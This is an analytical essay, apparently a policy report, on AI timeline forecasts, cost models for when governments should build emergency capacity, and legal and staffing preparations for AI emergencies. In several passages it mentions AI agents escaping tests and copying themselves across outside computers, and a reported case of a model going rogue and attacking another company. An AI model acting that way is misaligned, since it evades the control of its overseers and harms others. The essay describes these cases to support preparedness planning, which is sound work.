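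The grading exercise had the same limitation. In July the AI Futures Project judged that progress on the scenario's measures was behind schedule, yet by November it estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can be too fast on most of the quantities that are easy to check and still be too slow on the one that matters most.

### Are the forecasters predicting the same event?

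Estimates in late 2026 range from next year to the next century, but they describe different events. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast several times. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) quotes him in December 2025 expecting AGI in five to ten years, in May expecting it around 2030 or sooner, and in October expecting it in two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. His definition of AGI is demanding because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity.

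Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his middle 80 per cent range runs from three to 100 years away. When Ord wrote in March, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave 2040 for full automation. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that the METR findings should move dates earlier, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

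| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Zvi | The same | Under 50 per cent in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
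| Metaculus crowd | AGI under the platform's own criteria | Median about 2033 | Early 2026 |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 | March 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | 2023 |

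Some of the spread arises because the forecasts date different events. A company could automate its AI research years before employers had replaced most office workers, so the first and last rows could both be right. But AI that can automate all white-collar work is similar to machines outperforming humans at every task, except that it leaves out physical labour. Lifland and colleagues give the former roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028, about 20 years before the survey's median date for the latter. The survey is three years old, and its respondents might answer differently now, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

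Extrapolation can give even earlier dates than those in the table. The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is a conditional calculation, not a median, but it gives a much earlier date than Cotra's 2020 model, which pointed to 2050.

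### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts of AI progress can affect that progress. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. The semiconductor industry then based its shared planning on it, and each company had to keep up or fall behind its rivals. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to have a similar effect, because optimistic ones attract money and skilled people, which can bring advances forward, while pessimistic ones can do the reverse.

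Companies also make forecasts to audiences whose decisions affect the companies themselves. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the papers for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the level of AI-driven acceleration that its own safety policy calls dramatic. Cotra thinks it already has. Investors may read this as a reason to buy. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. A planner who treats his dates purely as estimates may therefore be misled.

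A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If governments and companies agreed, no Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027, and the forecast would look wrong to anyone who had forgotten that it was conditional. Ord expects people to dismiss the forecasters if 2027 passes without the predicted events, because many readers took the scenario for a firm prediction. Later warnings, including better-founded ones, would then be harder to act on.

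### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals. They rate three as high: growth in the computing power available for training, company investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve as developers add computing power and data. They rate forecasts of economic impact and predictions of specific years as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

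Even the three strong signals overlap, because investment pays for computing and forecasters watch both when they revise their dates. The largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure when the review appeared, but many of them also make the boldest predictions, and some may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind a rival. If the companies are wrong about what the spending will achieve, all three signals could mislead at once.

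Revisions to a forecast ought to go in both directions, because a good forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts both ways. Most other forecasts have moved earlier for years, which suggests that forecasters were slow to absorb evidence they already had. Zvi makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been publicly describing their internal pace of development. But moving the dates even earlier to correct for this would be risky, because nobody knows whether forecasters have now caught up or gone too far.

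Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical importance, and that what matters is the shift in informed estimates towards the near term. That is reasonable for a government that already has its preparations in place. But if a testing team does not yet exist and takes three years to build, the gap between those dates is as long as the time needed to build it.

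## When does knowing the date change what should be done?

The agency that needs three years to build its team can safely wait for a clear signal if that signal will arrive at least three years before onset. If the warning time is shorter than this lead time, the agency must build some capacity before any signal comes or accept that it may be late. Cryptographers make a similar comparison to decide when to replace a code.

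The warning time and the time needed to prepare are both uncertain, so waiting is safe only if a short warning still leaves enough time for work that runs late. Suppose a team takes three years to build, and the warning is equally likely to be two years or six. The average warning is four years, but an agency that waits will be late half the time. If officials also spend six months debating whether a signal is real, the agency needs three and a half years' warning. Better monitoring may lengthen the warning, but an agency that can't count on having enough must weigh the drawbacks of starting early against the harm of being late.

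### What delay costs

Suppose onset has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year, which puts the median about three and a half years away. The agency pays 10 units of money up front to build the team. Building takes three years, and the team then costs 2 units a year until onset. If the team is ready before onset, it averts a loss of D. Money counts the same whenever the agency spends it.

The chance that onset has not come after t years is e^(-0.2t), so a team started today is ready in time with probability e^(-0.6), or about 0.549. A team that is ready in time waits another five years on average, which costs 10 in upkeep. The expected upkeep is therefore 5.49, and adding the building cost gives an expected total of 15.49. The value of starting today is 0.549D − 15.49, which is positive if D is more than about 28.

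Suppose a forecast puts onset in year 7, and the agency starts building in year 4 to be ready just in time. If the true hazard is still 0.2 a year, the chance that the team is ready before onset is e^(-1.4), or about 0.25. There is a 45 per cent chance that onset has not come by year 4. If it hasn't, the agency faces the same choice as today, because the expected wait does not get shorter under a constant hazard. Starting in year 4 is therefore worth 45 per cent as much as starting now. If D is 100, that is about 18 instead of 39. So if the capacity would be worth building in year 4, the agency does better to build it now.

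People who disagree about the hazard rate may still agree about the budget. In this example, building breaks even at a loss of 10·e^(3h) + 2/h, where h is the hazard rate. A higher hazard rate raises the first term because the team is more often late, and lowers the second because the agency pays upkeep for less time.

| Hazard rate per year | Median wait for onset | Chance the team is ready | Break-even loss D |
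|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 86 per cent | 52 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 74 per cent | 33 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 55 per cent | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 22 per cent | 49 |
| 1 | 8 months | 5 per cent | 203 |

If the loss is 60, the agency should start today whether the median is 14 years away or 17 months. If the loss is 40, people who forecast the earliest and latest dates would both vote against the team, and those in between would vote for it. The rate of 0.2 is close to the most favourable one for this team, so the example somewhat overstates the case for building it. But estimates of the damage from an AI emergency probably vary far more than the break-even losses in the first four rows do, so a better estimate of the damage could matter more than a better date.

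### When waiting is better

The case for starting at once depends on the hazard staying constant. Suppose instead that planners know onset will come within half a year of year 7. If the agency starts in year 3.5, the team will be ready by year 6.5, which is as safe as starting today. The expected cost falls from 18 to 11 because the agency pays for about six months of upkeep instead of four years. A less precise forecast saves less, because the agency has to start earlier to be safe. If onset could come up to three years before or after year 7, the agency has to start in year 1 to be ready by year 4, the earliest plausible date.

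Waiting can also be better when the hazard is low now and rises later. Suppose the rate is 0.02 a year for six years and 0.5 after that. A team started today is ready 94 per cent of the time at an expected cost of 19. A team started in year 3 is ready 89 per cent of the time at a cost of 13. Waiting is better unless D is more than about 111. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* applies the same reasoning to donors who want to fund AI safety research. In its model, donors should invest all their money and spend none yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade. Once the median date is a few decades away or less, they should spend about 3 per cent of their capital a year. Donors have an extra reason to wait because their savings earn a return, while most agencies' budgets do not.

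Toby Ord's March forecast, with its median of 2038, is a more realistic test. It implies a hazard of about 3.5 per cent a year for the first three years, 6.5 per cent until 2038 and under 2 per cent afterwards. At those rates, waiting three years to start the team would save about 5.9 but lower the chance of being ready from 90 to 74 per cent, so waiting would be worthwhile only if D were below about 37. If the low rate after 2038 persisted, the agency would expect to spend about 67 on upkeep, and the team would be worth building only if D were above about 85. On Ord's dates, then, any team worth building is worth starting now, and the harder decision is how long to keep paying for it.

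Building is wasted if it takes longer than any plausible wait for onset. Suppose everyone agrees that onset will come within two years. The three-year team then costs 10 and averts nothing, and the agency should buy something it can finish sooner. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They treat this as an argument for urgency, which holds for work that more money or effort can speed up. But some work, such as a legislative process or a security clearance, has a fixed minimum length.

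The date matters differently for measures that a government or company can use only once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a leading developer that uses a 12-month lead over its rivals to pause development and move its research computing to safety. Safety knowledge gained early reduces risk over more of the remaining development, but more of its value is lost before later models arrive. Waiting is better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and worse if the danger is rising or much of it has already passed. A standing team doesn't have to choose one moment to act, because it can respond whenever a jump begins.

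### What a forecast is worth

In *What is a good forecast?*, the weather-forecasting specialist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happens, from its value, which is how much decision-makers benefit from using it. A very good forecast can have no value. In *What makes a good prophecy?*, Harford (2024) describes a conference guest who asked whether Harford's forecast would be as good as the previous keynote speaker's. That speaker, a scientist, had warned in the autumn of 2019 of a deadly global pandemic. Harford asked whether the guest had done anything differently as a result, already knowing that the answer was no.

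Suppose a perfect forecast gave the agency the exact date of onset. If onset were less than three years away, the agency would not build, saving 10. Otherwise it would start building exactly three years ahead and pay no upkeep. At a hazard of 0.2, the forecast would save an average of 4.51 in wasted building and 5.49 in upkeep, so it would be worth 10. It would be worth no more even if D were a thousand, because knowing the date doesn't help the team build faster, and the chance of being ready stays at 55 per cent.

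A forecaster who can see only two years ahead is worth 3.3 to the agency, and only by advising it not to prepare. One who can see three years ahead is worth the full 10, and seeing further adds nothing. This fits a more general result. *Valuing predictability* models someone who faces costs in adjusting to a changing environment, and finds that short-run accuracy is often more important than long-run accuracy, even when those costs are high. The agency needs accuracy at its own lead time, so a forecast for 2040 would be of little use to it in 2026.

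Errors are harmful if the agency relies on the forecaster instead of building now. Suppose the forecaster sees three years ahead and never raises a false alarm, but sometimes misses an onset. When D is 100, relying on the forecaster is still better than building now if the forecaster misses fewer than one onset in five. When D is 1,000, the forecaster must miss fewer than about one in fifty. AI forecasters are far less reliable than that, and the speed-up reported in November surprised even the AI Futures Project.

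*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) also finds that small improvements in a forecast help little. It compares a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. Moving from near certainty in the wrong date to near certainty in the right one, and changing the spending plan to match, raised the modelled chance of success by 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the direction of the change. But when the funder's confidence in either date moved by less than ten percentage points, the gain was small or zero. These figures rest on Cook's guesses about the model's inputs. Most monthly revisions to AI forecasts are probably this small, though the AI Futures Project's November revision may be larger.

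A large difference in dates changes some decisions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the date is 2027, recruiting school and university students is worth much less, and so is supporting candidates for junior political offices who might later rise to senior ones. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are worth most if the date is early. But according to the note, a planner who expects a late date can't always postpone slow projects without harm, since some of them only work if they start early.

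Forecasts would be more useful if they showed how a decision changes the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given a 20 per cent chance of an event learn little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as estimates of how the expected date would change with different levels of investment or a diplomatic agreement.

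### Waiting in order to learn

Economists have a well-developed argument for waiting before an irreversible decision. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. He concluded that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing natural land.

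Option value is the gain from deciding after some news instead of before it. Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either 10 or −6, with equal chances, and doing nothing is worth 0. Someone who must decide today will go ahead, for an average gain of 2. Someone who can wait and find out will go ahead only in the good case, for an average gain of 5. The option value is the difference, 3. In general it is E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the values of the two choices and E is the average over everything that might happen. It can never be negative. The same formula gives a forecast's value to the agency, with the forecast as the news.

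Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 book. A company that can build a factory at any time holds something like a financial option, and building uses the option up. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this theory and the environmental one are formally equivalent. Fisher also stated that, in both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. At a constant hazard rate, the agency learns nothing about the date by waiting except that onset has not yet come, and that doesn't change the odds for the following year.

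Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which a pollution policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and averts damage worth $2.5 billion on average. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should adopt it at once. But if the government will find out in ten years whether the damage is high or low, waiting is better by $87 million, because there is a 50 per cent chance it will learn that the policy isn't worth the money. This assumes that 2 per cent of the pollution disappears naturally each year. If only 1 per cent does, the pollution added during the delay does more lasting harm, and adopting the policy today is better by $162 million.

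The agency's building cost is like the policy's cost, and the loss from being unprepared is like the lasting pollution. How the two compare depends mostly on the size of the loss and whether useful news will arrive before onset. If the only clear news about an AI capability is its first use, the agency learns of it too late to build. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified extra conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right.

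Long lead times weaken the case for waiting. A company that waits for high prices before building a plant may finish it after prices have fallen. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that more uncertainty discourages investment if building is quick. If building takes long enough, more uncertainty can encourage investment over some range of uncertainty, and that range widens as building time increases.

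Building part of the capacity early can also give the agency the option of finishing quickly later. Suppose it spends 2 over the next two years on vetting specialists, agreeing terms with developers and reserving secure computers, then 0.4 a year to maintain those arrangements. It spends the remaining 8 only when a signal comes, and completes the team within a year. If the signal reliably comes a year before onset, the team is ready as often as before, 55 per cent of the time, but the expected cost falls from about 15.5 to 7.5. Without the early spending, a year's warning would be too short to be useful.

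According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, being able to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while being able to sell the investment raises it. An agency can often recover part of the cost of investing early by reassigning its specialists or using their computers for something else, but it can rarely make up for the years it loses by waiting.

### Dividing effort between early and late dates

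In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people see distant threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential less clearly than near ones. Specific research done decades early may address the wrong threat, and Ord thought it could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. Training people, building institutions and correcting a mistaken strategy are worth more if done early, because their benefits last or grow. General resources such as money and political influence also keep their value if the threat turns out to be different from the one people expected.

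This favours spending early on the general parts of the agency's team, such as recruitment and legal powers, and leaving narrow technical work until the danger is clearer. Ord's figures were rough judgements, and the survey he relied on put human-level AI around 2040, then at least 25 years away. Much less time may remain now, and it is easier to tell which research will be useful when the danger is near.

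Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on its safety, so each extra hour will add less. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort, which makes an hour's value inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will receive.

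Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave rough estimates. Their median estimate was that AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following 50. They also estimated that work on the early case was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it would need, and that the late case would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an hour spent on the early case was worth about three times as much as an hour spent on the late one. A second model, in which work done now attracts more people later, favoured the late case by a factor of about 1.5. Estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the low end would reverse the first result. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two cases were of similar value and that people were probably investing too little in the early one.

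Using a later model, Cook and Corlouer (2022) estimated in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. Funders were then spending at most 3 per cent. The best schedule usually beat spending only the interest by 5 to 15 per cent, a modest gain, like the gain from better forecasts.

### The Parkfield earthquake

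A long experiment at Parkfield, California, shows what can happen when a forecast of the date is wrong but the preparation stays in place. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near the town in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of 12 to 32 years that averaged about 22. In 1985 the seismologists Bakun and Lindh forecast, with 95 per cent confidence, that the next one would come before 1993 (Michael and Langbein, 1993, *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*). It was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council had approved.

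The forecast was an important reason for choosing Parkfield for a major monitoring study, and by 1993 the area had 28 networks of instruments. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the State of California led the work, which involved more than 100 researchers, according to USGS's *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured*. The forecast window closed without an earthquake, but the instruments kept running and recorded a magnitude 6.0 earthquake on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the deadline.

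CISN's *Comparison with the forecast* concludes that the earthquake matched some parts of the 1985 forecast but not all. The place and size were about right, and the scientists needed those to decide where to put the instruments. The date would have mattered if somebody had used it to decide when to remove them. The records were valuable to engineers as well as seismologists. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from a quake that came 16 years late* reports that instruments made about 100 recordings within 10 kilometres of the epicentre. For that zone, building designers had previously relied on computer simulations whose results varied widely.

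Parkfield is a favourable case for standing capacity because the fault was almost certain to slip again eventually, whereas a particular AI emergency may never happen, and because the instruments only had to record the earthquake, not stop it. The experiment also failed to meet one of its aims, which was to find signs that would allow a short-term prediction. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious signs, even with instruments all around the fault. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable, and recommended working on better predictions of where the ground would shake and how strongly.

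## What should governments be able to do before a jump comes?

The scientists at Parkfield got the date of the earthquake wrong, but they knew where it would strike and what they wanted to record. An agency preparing for an AI capability jump may not know where an emergency will occur or what form it will take. It could be a stolen model, an engineered virus or an AI agent copying itself across rented computers, and few governments can afford to prepare fully for each. Capability-based planning lets officials prepare without ranking these threats by likelihood. They list the tasks a government would have to perform in an emergency and count how many different emergencies would require each one.

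### Planning from tasks

The method grew out of US defence planning, and Paul Davis of RAND described a version of it in 2002. Planners write each requirement as a verb and an object, such as "trace infections", without specifying an enemy or a date. The US Department of Homeland Security applied the idea to civil emergencies in its 2007 Target Capabilities List. Officials took 15 national planning scenarios, worked out what responders would have to do in each, and merged those tasks into one list.

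Probabilities still matter in this kind of planning, but rough ones are often enough. Suppose an agency can afford only one of two investments. A laboratory that identifies engineered viruses would avert 80 units of damage in a biological emergency and none in any other. A crisis centre that can summon experts and coordinate agencies would avert 30 units in any emergency. The laboratory is the better choice only if more than 37.5 per cent of emergencies would be biological, so officials need to agree only on whether the share is above or below that figure.

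Robust Decision Making is a method for making hard choices under deep uncertainty. As Mengesha describes it, analysts test candidate strategies against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where each one fails, so that officials can debate trade-offs they understand. Officials who plan from a single forecast tend either to reach gridlock, because they can't agree on its assumptions, or to become overconfident in a plan that fails if events turn out differently.

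A poor choice of scenarios can skew a national plan. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 American scenarios were about terrorism. A task needed in every terrorist attack but in no other disaster would have counted in 12 scenarios, while one needed in every other kind of disaster would have counted in three. This would have weighted the plan's list of tasks toward terrorism whether or not anyone had forecast that four emergencies in five would be terrorist attacks. The scenarios also stayed the same, so the list reflected a mid-2000s view of the threats long after they had changed.

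Britain's influenza plan prepared for only one version of a pandemic and overlooked spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this left the response to COVID-19 ineffective. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how systems depend on one another. A good set of scenarios therefore needs several versions of each kind of emergency, as well as different kinds.

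### A pilot for AI emergencies

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI. They covered four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological harm and cyberattack. For each class they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers, giving 32 slots in all. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. One slot could hold a scenario in which many criminals run their own attacking agents, and another a scenario in which a single company's agent escapes from a test by accident. When several scenarios fitted a slot, the team preferred the more severe. The finished library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

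Stating the questions in advance lets other people see what the library leaves out. The questions on biological harm cover intent, whether the user is authorised, and how widely people have access to the technology. None is about how a disease spreads, so a planner who applied them to influenza could still have missed that people can be infected without symptoms.

The team then listed 65 response functions. Each pairs an action, such as containing, with a target, such as an AI system already in use. For a given function and scenario, a rater asks three yes-or-no questions, called gates. The function is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it. It is deployable if a competent government could carry it out in time without specific preparation. It is necessary if it has no realistic substitute and the response would fail without it.

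The first of two three-point scales rates effectiveness, from negligible to changing the course of the crisis. The second rates side effects, which the paper calls externalities, from money and staff time alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

The ratings depend on when the government acts. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test on day 0, cloud companies notice odd traffic on day 2, and copies are running in several countries by day 10. The function being rated is shutting down the computers the agent is using. The rater looks for the first day on which the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. Here that is day 2, so the rater scores effectiveness, necessity and side effects as of that day. For the deployable gate, the rater moves forward to the last point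 before delay makes the measure less effective or more harmful. If that is day 4, a government without a plan has two days to find the legal power, the staff and the right contacts.

Each decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking based on something a government might care about. A function's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

| Rule | What the function must do in a scenario |
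|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need, have at least a partial effect, and avoid severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Have at least a partial effect and cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Have at least a partial effect and no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, counting only scenarios that threaten human existence |

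### What the pilot found

Of the 13 functions the team rated, it judged that a government would have to prepare 12 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological harm and 36 per cent for cyberattack. The last two gaps are probably smaller because existing institutions already deal with disease and computer crime.

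Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 functions at once. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of performing each one, and the response failed whenever any was missing, the response would work only 28 per cent of the time. Perfecting a single function would raise that to 31 per cent. Biological scenarios had few indispensable functions, so improving one of them could do more good. The figure of 12 may be too high, because the paper also counts a function as necessary if an essential measure depends on it.

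Most of the rules produced similar rankings. Two coordination functions, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came first or close to first under nearly all of them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has settled its attitude to risk. However, the rules overlap by design. All five require at least a partial effect, and the no-regret and do-no-harm rules differ only in how much harm they tolerate. The decisive-only rule, which sets a different requirement, changed the ranking. Mobilising institutions met its conditions in 4 per cent of scenarios, about one in the library, while containing a system already in use met them in 32 per cent, or about nine. So a government that wants its spending to be useful often would start with coordination, while one that wants to be able to stop a crisis would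 start with containment.

Preparing for scenarios that threaten human existence, as well as for global catastrophes, added only four functions to the list: containing computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. But the library has only seven existential scenarios, and the team had not graded the cyber scenarios for severity, although hacking is where AI has departed most clearly from its past trend this year.

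The evidence behind all of these results is thin. The team rated 13 of the 65 functions, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Rating every function against 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 pairings, each with up to five judgements, and a reliable result would need several raters. The team tried using language models as raters, but nobody has yet checked them properly against experts. The team also gave every scenario equal weight, so the ranking may have the same flaw as the American list.

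The pilot also does not cover when to invest. The deployable gate gives part of the answer, because a government can put off investing in any function it could improvise. For the other functions, it needs lead times and costs, as the agency did when deciding whether to build its testing team, and the pilot includes no estimates of either.

### The laws and offices behind the tasks

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) sets out what a government would need to perform such tasks. The two lawyers, who work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that governments will have to oversee it to some degree, and that the capacity to do so takes years to build. They think almost any realistic sum would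 be worth spending on that capacity.

Much of Winter and Bullock's list concerns information. Transparency duties require a company to publish its safety policies, while reporting duties require it to tell an agency things that would be unwise to publish, such as how it protects its models from theft. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their estimate, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The companies did not object to the principle, but the rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits to check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it.

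Employees may know of dangers that a company doesn't report. California's frontier AI law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job includes assessing or managing them. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect anyone who tells the proper agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

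Agencies must also be able to pass on what they learn, and setting up secure channels during an emergency could take too long. Winter and Bullock want channels between agencies and with allies. They also want guidance assuring companies that they can share safety information without breaking competition law.

Legal definitions can become outdated quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have needed another bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update the definition of which models count. They also favour rules that take effect only when a trigger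 occurs.

Their other proposals include supporting independent testers and giving the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a permanent legal basis and more money. They want the government to write detailed security standards for AI companies and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. If tests reveal a danger, a company can delay releasing its model, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the model. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has passed something better. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill.

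These measures would help a government learn about a danger and decide what to do, but they add little to its power to stop one. The pilot found that containment was most often the decisive function. The gap is partly deliberate, since Winter and Bullock left out broader emergency powers for fear that governments would abuse them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, fills part of the gap by recommending contingency plans, regular exercises with companies, and a formal review after each incident.

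Reporting laws also achieve little if the agency receiving the reports cannot act on them, however promptly they arrive. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues object that such laws assume an agency can work out who or what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage.

### Bringing in outside experts quickly

Most of the people with the right skills work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by researchers at LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, looks at how the US government could bring them in within days or weeks. Employing hundreds of specialists permanently at private-sector salaries would cost too much, and some of their knowledge would soon be out of date.

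Even the fast routes into US federal employment usually take three to six months. One route cannot take people from for-profit companies, which rules out staff at the leading AI developers. Another accepts them but bars them from doing work that regular staff already do. A Secret clearance generally takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. People who are not US citizens cannot get a clearance, though immigrants make up a large share of top US AI talent. Company shares also create conflicts of interest, and few people would sell theirs for a few weeks of public service.

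O'Brien, Williams and colleagues make six recommendations. The most ambitious is a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs, obtain clearances in advance and serve for up to 130 days a year. Former officials warned that civilian reserves often fail because people are confused about who is in charge, so members would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. The cheaper recommendations include a survey of the experts agencies already employ and contracts that pay specialists to stay on call.

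A reserve would follow the example of the agency that spent a little on early vetting so that it could complete its team within a year of a warning. The government would finish clearing reservists before an emergency began. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost about $1 million, not counting training and pay.

The plan doesn't depend on guessing the emergency correctly. In one of the report's seven scenarios, a spying agent built by US intelligence breaks out of a test and spreads across outside networks. Eight months after the report appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The developer and the purpose were different, but both cases would need investigators who can work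 out how an agent escaped and what it did next.

A reserve may be short of people in a crisis, because AI companies will need their best staff too and may refuse to release them. If a company's own model caused the emergency, its employees would know the most about the model but have the strongest conflict of interest. The government would need reservists from several companies, from universities and from nonprofit laboratories, and rules about who may work on what.

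Experts also need to know whom to call. Chatham House, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, found that people built response networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 instead of beforehand. With AI there may be less time to do this. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend checking now which laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response, and whether officials already have working relationships with them.

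Mengesha has also proposed a more formal arrangement, a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then compare the plans to find organisations that each expect the other to act first. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computers, and those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a bond. But companies value their freedom to improvise and may resist writing down promises that cost them money.

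### Does more capacity lead to too much regulation?

One objection to these measures is that officials who gain the ability to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, but reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that most of the measures involve gathering information or recruiting staff, which gives officials little power to coerce anyone.

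In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI played only a peripheral role, even though it is part of the department. It seems to have tested the model days beforehand, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among people close to the president. Nobody in the government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

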